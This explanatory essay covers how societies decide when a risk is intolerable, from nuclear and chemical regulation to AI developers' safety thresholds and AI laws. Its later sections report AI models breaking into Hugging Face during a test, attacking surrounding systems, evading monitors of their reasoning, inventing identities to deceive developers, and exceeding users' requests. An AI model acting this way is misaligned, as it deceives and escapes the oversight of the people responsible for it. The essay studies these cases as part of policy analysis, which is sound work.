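Slovic and his colleagues had extended this research to 81 hazards by 1987, when he summarised it in *Science*. Dread was the better predictor of people's views on regulation, and the more they dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Slovic argued that people also treat an accident as a signal of how well a technology is understood. A train wreck may kill many people without causing much alarm, because trains are well understood. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but people took it as evidence that the industry did not understand its own reactors. The accident led to expensive new rules and made utilities wary of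 building more reactors.

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) argues that news media, campaigners and officials may increase or reduce public concern about a hazard as they pass on information about it. This account is plausible, but it fits almost any outcome in hindsight, so it is less useful for predicting future ones.

### How well the findings have held up

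Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study online with 75 Americans. Their participants ranked the risks in much the same order as the Oregon group (a correlation of 0.83), and the same two dimensions appeared. Dread accounted for 37% of the variation in the ratings, up from 21% in 1978.

The two dimensions explained about 60% of the differences in how risky things seemed, but only 21% of the differences in how much risk people would accept. Participants considered handguns the riskiest item but, on average, wanted hardly any reduction in that risk. Some answers are hard to take literally. People who had rated skiing as slightly less risky than average also said, on average, that it should be 12 times safer.

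Both studies were small, and both averaged people's answers before looking for patterns, which can make individuals appear more consistent than they are. The studies are good evidence that people care about more than the number of deaths, but much weaker evidence about the point at which a society will refuse a risk.

### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany's government agreed with the power companies in 2000 to phase out nuclear energy, but in 2010 a new government under Angela Merkel extended the reactors' lives. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Within days Merkel ordered a three-month halt for the seven oldest German reactors. Krümmel, a newer reactor with a history of faults, was already out of service and stayed shut.

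Parliament asked for a new risk analysis, and the environment ministry assigned it to its panel of technical advisers, the Reactor Safety Commission, which had two months. The commission reported that a tsunami like Japan's was practically impossible in Germany and that German plants had better emergency power. According to the Federal Environment Ministry's *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants*, German plants were designed for earthquakes expected about once in 10,000 years and floods expected about once in 100,000, whereas Fukushima could not withstand a tsunami expected about once in 1,000 years. Older plants did not consistently do worse, because their owners had added emergency systems. The report made no specific recommendation about closing the seven oldest plants, according to the Umweltbundesamt's *RSK-Bericht zur Überprüfung der Kernkraftwerke vorgelegt*.

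The commission left important safety questions open. A translation of its summary, attached to the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League's *Recent Events at Fukushima, Japan* (2011), shows that it had not yet checked whether the plants' design limits were correct. It assumed that each plant matched its licence, and had to choose many of its criteria without a scientific analysis. Most operators had not given enough information about their batteries to show whether a plant could survive ten hours without mains or generator power. Four of the oldest reactors also had no proven protection against the crash of even a small aircraft. These findings justify more tests and perhaps some repairs, but the commission had not found a danger that required all 17 reactors to close. The League, an American campaign group, nevertheless argued that the exit had a sound technical basis.

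Merkel had also appointed an ethics commission, whose members included bishops, a trade union leader, the head of a chemicals company and Ortwin Renn, who helped develop the theory of social amplification. Some members rejected nuclear power categorically because they thought an accident could do damage without any clear limit, so it made no sense to multiply that damage by a small probability and compare the result with other risks. Others thought every source of energy had to be compared in this way.

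Both groups could support an exit because they agreed that Germany had less risky alternatives. *Germany's energy transition* (2011), by the Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply, recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade and keeping the eight idle reactors shut. It added that Fukushima had shaken confidence in expert judgements of safety, even among citizens outside the anti-nuclear movement. The technical commission could not restore that confidence with another expert judgement.

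Neither report seems to have determined the government's decision. In mid-May, the Polish research institute OSW (2011) predicted that the reports were unlikely to change the government's plans significantly. More than 100,000 people demonstrated for a rapid exit on 28 May, according to DW's *No delay* (2011). Two days later the government announced that it would close every reactor by 2022, and parliament voted for the exit on 30 June (Info Berlin, 2011).

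| Reactors | End of operation |
|---|---|
| Biblis A and B, Brunsbüttel, Isar 1, Krümmel, Neckarwestheim 1, Philippsburg 1, Unterweser | Lost their right to operate in August 2011 |
| Grafenrheinfeld | June 2015 |
| Gundremmingen B | December 2017 |
| Philippsburg 2 | December 2019 |
| Brokdorf, Grohnde, Gundremmingen C | December 2021 |
| Emsland, Isar 2, Neckarwestheim 2 | April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis |

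German law let parliament, but not the regulator, act on the change in public attitudes after Fukushima. The courts later ruled that the authorities had shut the Biblis reactors unlawfully during the three-month halt, partly because the regulator had not established the kind of danger the law required. But in 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament could speed up the exit because of Fukushima even without new findings about German reactors, though some owners were entitled to compensation.

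Fukushima alone can't explain Germany's exit from nuclear power. Britain's chief nuclear inspector reviewed the same disaster and saw no reason to curtail the operation of British plants, and France and the United States also kept most of theirs. Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement and a Green party that had been in government. After the accident, the country returned to a phase-out policy that it had adopted only a decade earlier and had recently abandoned.

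### Is fear a bad guide?

Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm makes regulators spend heavily on small risks and neglect larger ones. He described a New Hampshire waste site where the last stage of the clean-up would have cost $9.3 million. The soil was already clean enough for children to eat a little of it on 70 days a year, and the extra work would have raised that to 245 days. No children played there, because the site was a swamp. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, with some protection from politics, to set priorities across agencies.

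Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, added a psychological explanation, which he called "probability neglect". When an outcome is vivid enough, people react to it and largely ignore how likely it is. He cited an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For a $20 fine, a less vivid outcome, the medians were $1 and $18.

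Slovic replied that public attitudes contain "wisdom as well as error". A count of deaths gives the same weight to the death of a skier and that of a child living beside a chemical works, although only the skier chose the danger. It also leaves out who benefits, whether the people in charge are trustworthy and what a disaster would do to a community. In a review of Sunstein's *Laws of Fear*, Dan Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argued that people's views of risk often express their ideas of a good society, so handing such questions to experts would settle a political dispute without a vote. Sunstein answered that many people have the facts wrong, and that their values do not make a mistaken belief true.

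The two sides are partly talking about different things. Evidence can correct a factual belief, such as that a reactor accident would kill 100,000 people, but better statistics will not refute the view that neighbours should not have to bear a risk for other people's electricity, because that is a judgement about fairness. HSE acted on a fairness judgement over gas safety in rented homes.

But following the public's first reaction does not always lead to the fairer outcome. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated that Germany replaced its lost nuclear power mainly with coal and imported electricity. They put the cost of the exit at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. People who breathe coal smoke did not choose that risk either. A defender of the exit can reply that Germany could have closed its coal plants faster, and that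 the estimate depends on how one values a very unlikely catastrophe. Still, the ethics commission had justified the exit on the grounds that less risky alternatives were available, and for some years much of what replaced nuclear power was probably more dangerous.

### Is Europe more cautious than America?

The "precautionary principle" is a rule for acting before the evidence is complete. Governments adopted a mild version at a United Nations conference in Rio in 1992. Under that version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until the producer shows that it is safe. The European Union's treaties make precaution a basis of environmental policy but do not define it.

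Sunstein objected that the strong version of the precautionary principle offers no guidance, because a ban creates risks too. Examples include the coal Germany burned in place of nuclear power and the asbestos substitutes that worried Judge Smith. The mild version avoids this objection but leaves most of the decision open.

David Vogel, a political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that American rules on health, safety and the environment were generally stricter than Europe's from about 1960 to 1990, but that after 1990 Europe became stricter about chemicals, genetically modified food and hormones in beef, among other things. He attributed much of this change to public pressure. Mad cow disease and other food scandals had damaged Europeans' trust in regulators, while American politicians had become more divided over regulation.

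James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener, Brendon Swedlow and colleagues (2005) suspected that famous disputes gave a misleading picture of how American and European regulation differed. They compiled a list of almost 3,000 risks, drew 100 at random and judged whether the United States or Europe had regulated each more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. On average, they found no significant difference over the whole period. Europe became relatively stricter after about 1990, but the shift was modest, and the most common pattern for a single risk was no change. In *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), Wiener and other researchers added case studies in which the United States was more cautious, including fine-particle air pollution and the risk of mad cow disease in donated blood.

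A random sample is better for judging whether one legal system is more cautious overall. But it gives an obscure hazard the same weight as climate change, and it required reducing very different rules to a single score. Vogel deliberately studied risks that had become political issues. Both findings can be correct if public alarm changes the rules for a few prominent risks but not for others, which would also fit Slovic's work on dread.

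### When a disaster changes the rules

Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Wiener (2017) examined the aftermath of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in *Policy Shock*. They found that a disaster creates an opportunity for change but does not determine what governments do with it. Their response depends largely on which explanation of the disaster prevails, whether reformers have a proposal ready and how strongly the affected industry resists.

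Worse accidents don't always lead to stricter laws. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed a law within 17 months phasing in double hulls for tankers. The Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010 killed 11 workers and released far more oil. The government halted deepwater drilling for several months and broke up the agency that oversaw it, but Congress passed no comparable safety law. Double hulls were a simple remedy for one visible cause of tanker spills, whereas the explosion had many causes and the Gulf states depended on drilling for jobs.

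The book's cases can't show how often accidents lead to change, because the editors chose crises large enough to attract attention. Thousands of smaller accidents lead to no new rules. A strong reaction can also be a poor one, since officials in a hurry may focus on preventing a repeat of the last disaster and overlook other dangers. Balleisen and his colleagues therefore recommended permanent, independent investigators, like the American board that studies air crashes, who can establish the causes before a political explanation becomes accepted.

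## At what point have AI developers said a model is too risky to release?

In most of the cases so far, a government decided when a risk had become intolerable, often after people had died. AI developers have promised to decide in advance what risks they won't accept. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The companies included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each framework would explain when severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

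This use of the word is weaker than HSE's, because a company may go ahead once it judges that it has mitigated the risk enough. The commitments were also voluntary, and each company would set its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed them but said regulation would have to follow. More organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

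### Limits on risk and limits on ability

A risk threshold limits how likely a given harm may be. A capability threshold names something a model must not be able to do unless the developer has added safeguards. The Seoul commitments allowed either. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compared the two in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and found that companies had based their limits almost entirely on capabilities.

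Their example of a risk threshold is a rule that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a set amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Suppose the limit is one percentage point a year for an attack that costs $1 billion, and analysts estimate that 200 criminal groups will attempt one that year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the model. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 2%. If the model doubles each group's chance, the total rises by almost two points to just under 4%, and the company may not release it. If safeguards hold each group's chance to 1.4 in 10,000, the total rises by less than one point to about 2.8%, and the company may release it.

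Nobody knows how many groups there are or how likely they are to succeed. If there are only 50, the total rises from 0.5% to 1%, and the same model passes without safeguards.

To apply a capability threshold, a company needs only to test the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets one for hacking. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

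OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested a new model, Astra, against this threshold. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently revealed flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web page. It also found a way for an ordinary user to take full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, and did not need to estimate how many criminals would try to use the model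 to reach that conclusion.

Koessler and colleagues favored relying mainly on capability thresholds for the time being because of this ease of testing. Estimates of AI risk were still highly unreliable, and a company that must stay under a risk limit has an incentive to produce a low estimate. But a capability threshold doesn't show how much harm to expect. A company can also set it wherever is convenient, whereas a risk limit fixed in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that the risk was acceptable.

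Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended using a risk threshold to set the capability threshold. In the example above, a limit of one percentage point would allow each group's chance of success to rise from 1 to about 1.5 in 10,000. The company would work out which abilities could help criminals that much, and then test for those abilities. Koessler and colleagues also thought that regulators had a better claim than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the decision involves weighing harms to some people against benefits to others.

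Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to supply the missing limits in 2025. They recommended intolerable-risk thresholds in eight areas, ranging from weapons and cyber attacks to discrimination and economic disruption, and argued for "good, not perfect" thresholds while data are scarce. OpenAI's framework is much narrower, covering only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because the harms did not meet its criteria, and said it would deal with them through its other policies.

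The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than the Seoul commitments. Companies that sign it must set criteria in advance for when a systemic risk is acceptable, and must justify them. The criteria must include levels of capability and may include estimates of risk. If a risk is not acceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead. The code lets each company propose its own limit, so it has no equivalent of HSE's 1 in 1,000. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets the code. OpenAI also keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

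### Riskier than what?

Most of these thresholds measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. The baseline matters because a terrorist can already use textbooks, search engines and other companies' models, so withholding a model that only repeats what those sources contain protects nobody.

Some developers measure a model's added risk against a baseline with a fixed date. OpenAI asks how much a model would help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a world where the best AI models are those from 2023. Fixing the date prevents a company from including its own previous model in the baseline.

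A moving baseline can hide a large increase in risk. Suppose a company may release any model that adds less than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, compared with the models already on sale. Ten releases that each add 0.9 points would raise the chance by nine points without breaking the rule. With a fixed baseline, the second release would exceed the limit.

OpenAI's capability thresholds for biological weapons use 2021 as a baseline, but its safety advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards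 stronger than the rival's.

A reasonable argument for this clause is that if a dangerous ability is already freely available, OpenAI's restrictions mostly inconvenience honest users. But the clause also lets the least careful company influence the standard for everyone else, and a rival with a similar clause could cite OpenAI's lower standard to justify lowering its own. The requirement to stay more protective slows this process but doesn't stop it, because OpenAI need only be slightly better than a company that may be doing very little.

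### What the frameworks require

Anthropic and OpenAI both worry about weapons and about AI that speeds up AI research, but they draw the lines in different places.

| | OpenAI, version of April 2025 | Anthropic, version of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps novices make known threats. Critical: helps experts develop highly dangerous new ones, or does all the technical work itself | Helps people with basic technical training make weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A further threshold covers new weapons |
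| Hacking | High: automates attacks on reasonably protected targets. Critical: see above | No separate threshold |
| AI research | Critical: outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress |
| Sabotage by the AI itself | No threshold of its own, but safeguards must allow for it | Has enough access and independence to make sabotage with catastrophic consequences plausible |
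| What the company promises | No release at High without sufficient safeguards. At Critical, halt development until it has specified adequate ones | Carry out its own safety plans and publish reports on the risk. No unconditional promise to halt |

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is "double the rate" of progress, which means fitting two years of progress into one. If a normal year made training nine times more effective, a year at double the rate would make it 81 times more effective, because the gains multiply. OpenAI's threshold is progress five times as fast as in 2024. The companies use different baselines, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but AI research would probably reach Anthropic's threshold first, while reaching OpenAI's has the stronger consequence.

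Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Once a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards are good enough, and releases the model only if an internal body accepts it. In the British nuclear industry, government inspectors decide whether to accept a safety case.

OpenAI makes its decisions internally too. A group of its leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which top management may accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the process. The framework provides for outside testing in some cases but gives the testers no power to stop a release.

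### Loosening the promise to halt

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put the required protections in place before they reached the next level of danger. Anthropic (2026) dropped that commitment in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's reason was that one company cannot make the world safe by stopping alone. If it paused while others carried on with weaker protection, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Strong protection against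 model theft by well-resourced attackers, for example, is a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also made some commitments that apply only when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

Google DeepMind had similarly written a year earlier that whether it adopted some safeguards might depend on whether other developers did. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of both companies had suggested that no single developer could slow down without help from regulators.

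The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken a promise, and that some now considered every such commitment by an AI company worthless. GovAI defended the company, pointing out that it had not lowered any of its existing protections and had added public reports on the overall risk from its models.

Anthropic is right that its rivals affect how much good a pause would do. But the old promise was meant for situations where stopping would be expensive, and competition is what makes it expensive. A company that will halt only if its competitors do has given the public little more than a forecast of its own behaviour. It has also been honest about that, which is better than keeping a pledge on paper and dropping it when it is needed.

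Under the revised policy, Anthropic's reports explain whether the company thinks the benefits of its models to the world justify the risks of training or releasing them. HSE weighs risks against benefits only when the risks are tolerable. The policy recommends what developers should be able to show at each threshold, but it no longer commits Anthropic to refusing a given level of risk whatever the benefits.

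Anthropic does not put numbers on the risk either. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment, in which a model has harmful aims its developers have not detected, is "very unlikely", and that the expected harm from the problems Anthropic knows about is "low". These are judgements about risk and not only about capability, so they partly provide what Koessler and colleagues wanted. But two readers could both accept "very unlikely" while assuming probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred.

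### OpenAI reaches its own limit

OpenAI kept its promise to halt and had to act on it in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolating the model from the internet, and let the rest continue.

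OpenAI was already worried because agents running on a different one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test the previous month. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The company also tightened several requirements, including that automated monitors watch all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models used tools. This monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered.

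OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on how one reads the framework. It required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted some development and wrote the requirements for the rest as it went along, which complies on a generous reading. On a stricter reading, the company would have had to stop all work on Astra and write down the standard before continuing. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

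Still, the threshold delayed a flagship product and led OpenAI to limit access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities, at first to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also warned customers that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. These measures restricted Astra's release but did not rule it out. OpenAI's framework allows release even at the highest threshold once the company judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company has published no figure for how much risk may remain.

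OpenAI's main evidence was that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests in tests designed to trick it, against 59% for Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. But comparing each model with its predecessor means the baseline changes with every release. Astra's improvement on Sol doesn't show that it is safe enough, and a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

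Some of the evidence pointed the other way. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that its monitors read. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI and the institute used different tests, and the results differed so much that the choice of test can decide whether a model passes.

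### Two models held back

Anthropic's best-known refusal came in April 2026, two months after it dropped its promise to pause. It withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in June. It found a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

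Anthropic's policy has no threshold defined by hacking ability, at least in the July 2026 version, so the company seems to have restricted Mythos on its own judgement rather than under a rule. Soon afterwards, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Like Britain in its first decision on Huawei, Anthropic was now deciding which uses to allow and under what controls.

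On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that it showed high levels of deception. It was also too willing to go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back.

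Jain's reasons concern how the model tends to behave, while OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier even though it was at the highest level for hacking, so capability alone can't explain why OpenAI did not release the other model. The Preparedness Framework treats good behaviour as one of several possible safeguards and mentions deception among the problems that a company's safeguards must withstand, but it does not set a level of deception at which OpenAI must cancel a release. Press accounts of the decision name no threshold from the framework, and "the bar" may be an internal standard that outsiders have not seen.

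Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for scrapping the model but thought it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was the company's to make. A developer loses money and customers by holding back its best model, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also argued against the suspicion that OpenAI wanted publicity for how powerful its models were, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

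In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how the company had reached it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a manufacturer to sell. He also said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

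Without that information, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it was being cautious or the model was far too risky to release. Cancelling the launch also did not remove all the risk, because OpenAI planned to develop future versions from the same base model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so a model can do harm before any customer has used it.

On 30 November Anthropic went further than either company had in these two cases. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of all new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had given up its commitment to pause nine months earlier, and on 2 December the policy on its website was still the July version, which contains no unconditional promise to pause.

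## Which laws let governments stop an AI system?

Anthropic and OpenAI held back models in 2026 without a government order. European Union law allows such an order. California and New York mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Britain has no law written for frontier models. In November 2026, California's attorney general and a group of nonprofits separately asked judges to restrain AI companies, and both relied on laws much older than the technology.

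### The European list

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by what people do with them. High-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire, are legal if the supplier meets certain requirements. The Act bans practices in the top tier, which the European Commission calls "unacceptable risk".

The Act defines risk much as HSE does. But nobody has to measure a system's risk to find out whether it belongs in the top tier, because Article 5 lists the banned practices. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, nobody may sell or use AI for:

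- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques into decisions that are likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in a way that is likely to cause significant harm
- making realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent
- making child sexual abuse material
- scoring people on their behaviour or personality, if the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
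- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
- reading people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by their biometric data to infer their race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality
- identifying people in public places by live facial recognition and similar methods for law enforcement, with some exceptions.

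Only the bans on manipulation and exploitation depend on significant harm. A company that scrapes the internet to build a facial recognition database breaks the law even if the database harms nobody. But none of the bans covers a model that could help a terrorist make a virus, however dangerous the model is.

The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the banned practices inherently violate fundamental rights and EU values. HSE would call this an equity criterion because it rests on people's rights.

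The police exception is the part of Article 5 that comes closest to weighing one risk against another. Officers may use live facial recognition to look for missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find a suspect in certain serious crimes. They normally need permission from a court or an independent authority first. They must consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be without the system, and how using it would affect everyone's rights.

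### The bans added in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the bans on intimate images and child abuse material, and they took effect on 2 December, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission and regulators in Britain and Ireland had opened investigations into AI-generated sexualised images, such as those made by Grok, the AI tool on the social network X.

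A supplier breaks the amendment if its system is meant to make such pictures, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the pictures without much technical work. A general image generator with good safeguards therefore stays legal. A ban on every system able to produce such pictures would have covered much of the industry, because many image generators can do so if a user tries hard enough. In practice, the amendment is closer to a product safety standard than to the flat ban on face scraping.

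*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, puts the maximum fine for any banned practice at €35 million or 7% of turnover. The regulation it describes postponed suppliers' main duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027.

### Can the Commission recall a model?

Frontier models come under another part of the Act, which covers general-purpose models. The Commission looks for "systemic risk", which is roughly a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models, could seriously affect public health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole, and could spread widely. The definition doesn't specify a probability or a number of deaths.

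The process normally starts with a test under the European Commission's *Article 92*, which lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model, appoint outside experts, and demand access, including to the source code. A company that refuses access faces a fine. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, *Article 93* allows the Commission to request safeguards. It may also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before any of this, the AI Office can hold talks with the company. If the company offers safeguards then, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

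Under the Act, a company that does not comply with a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act seems to require less evidence than American chemicals law, which sets a standard of "substantial evidence". It requires a "serious and substantiated concern" only for requests for safeguards. A request for a recall need only be "necessary and appropriate", even though a recall is the harsher measure. A company would probably argue that EU law requires every measure to be proportionate, and the courts have not yet settled the point.

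The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, and it does not appear to have recalled a model. It may also be unable to act against some of the models that worry people most, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research and development before putting them on the market. OpenAI was still testing the model behind the Hugging Face attack when the attack happened.

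### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human supervision, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

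HSE's limit for major accidents also uses 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency. SB 53 does not define how likely a risk must be to count as "material". The harm must also come from a single incident, so a model that contributed to one death in each of 60 separate incidents would not meet the definition.

The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that ignores its framework can be fined, which gives some legal force to the thresholds that companies set for themselves. But a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could weaken a promise to halt before having to keep it.

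New York came closer to giving its government the power to stop a model. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage, through weapons of mass destruction or criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The 2026 amendments removed the prohibition and replaced most of the text with language modelled on California's, including its definition of catastrophic risk.

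| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Harm that counts | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million for each violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
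| Can officials block a release as too dangerous? | No | No |

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether they were used in dangerous settings. Both states thus dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models but kept the duty to disclose. Fines of $1 million or $3 million will not stop a company whose new model may earn billions, though a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might hurt it more.

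### Britain's missing powers

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The first was that nobody had defined acceptable harms or set risk thresholds. Another was that the government lacked adequate powers to restrict or halt deployment. Thresholds and powers depend on each other, because an official who can halt a model still needs a test for when to do so, and a threshold that nobody can enforce is only advice. British nuclear inspectors have had both thresholds and the power to enforce them for decades.

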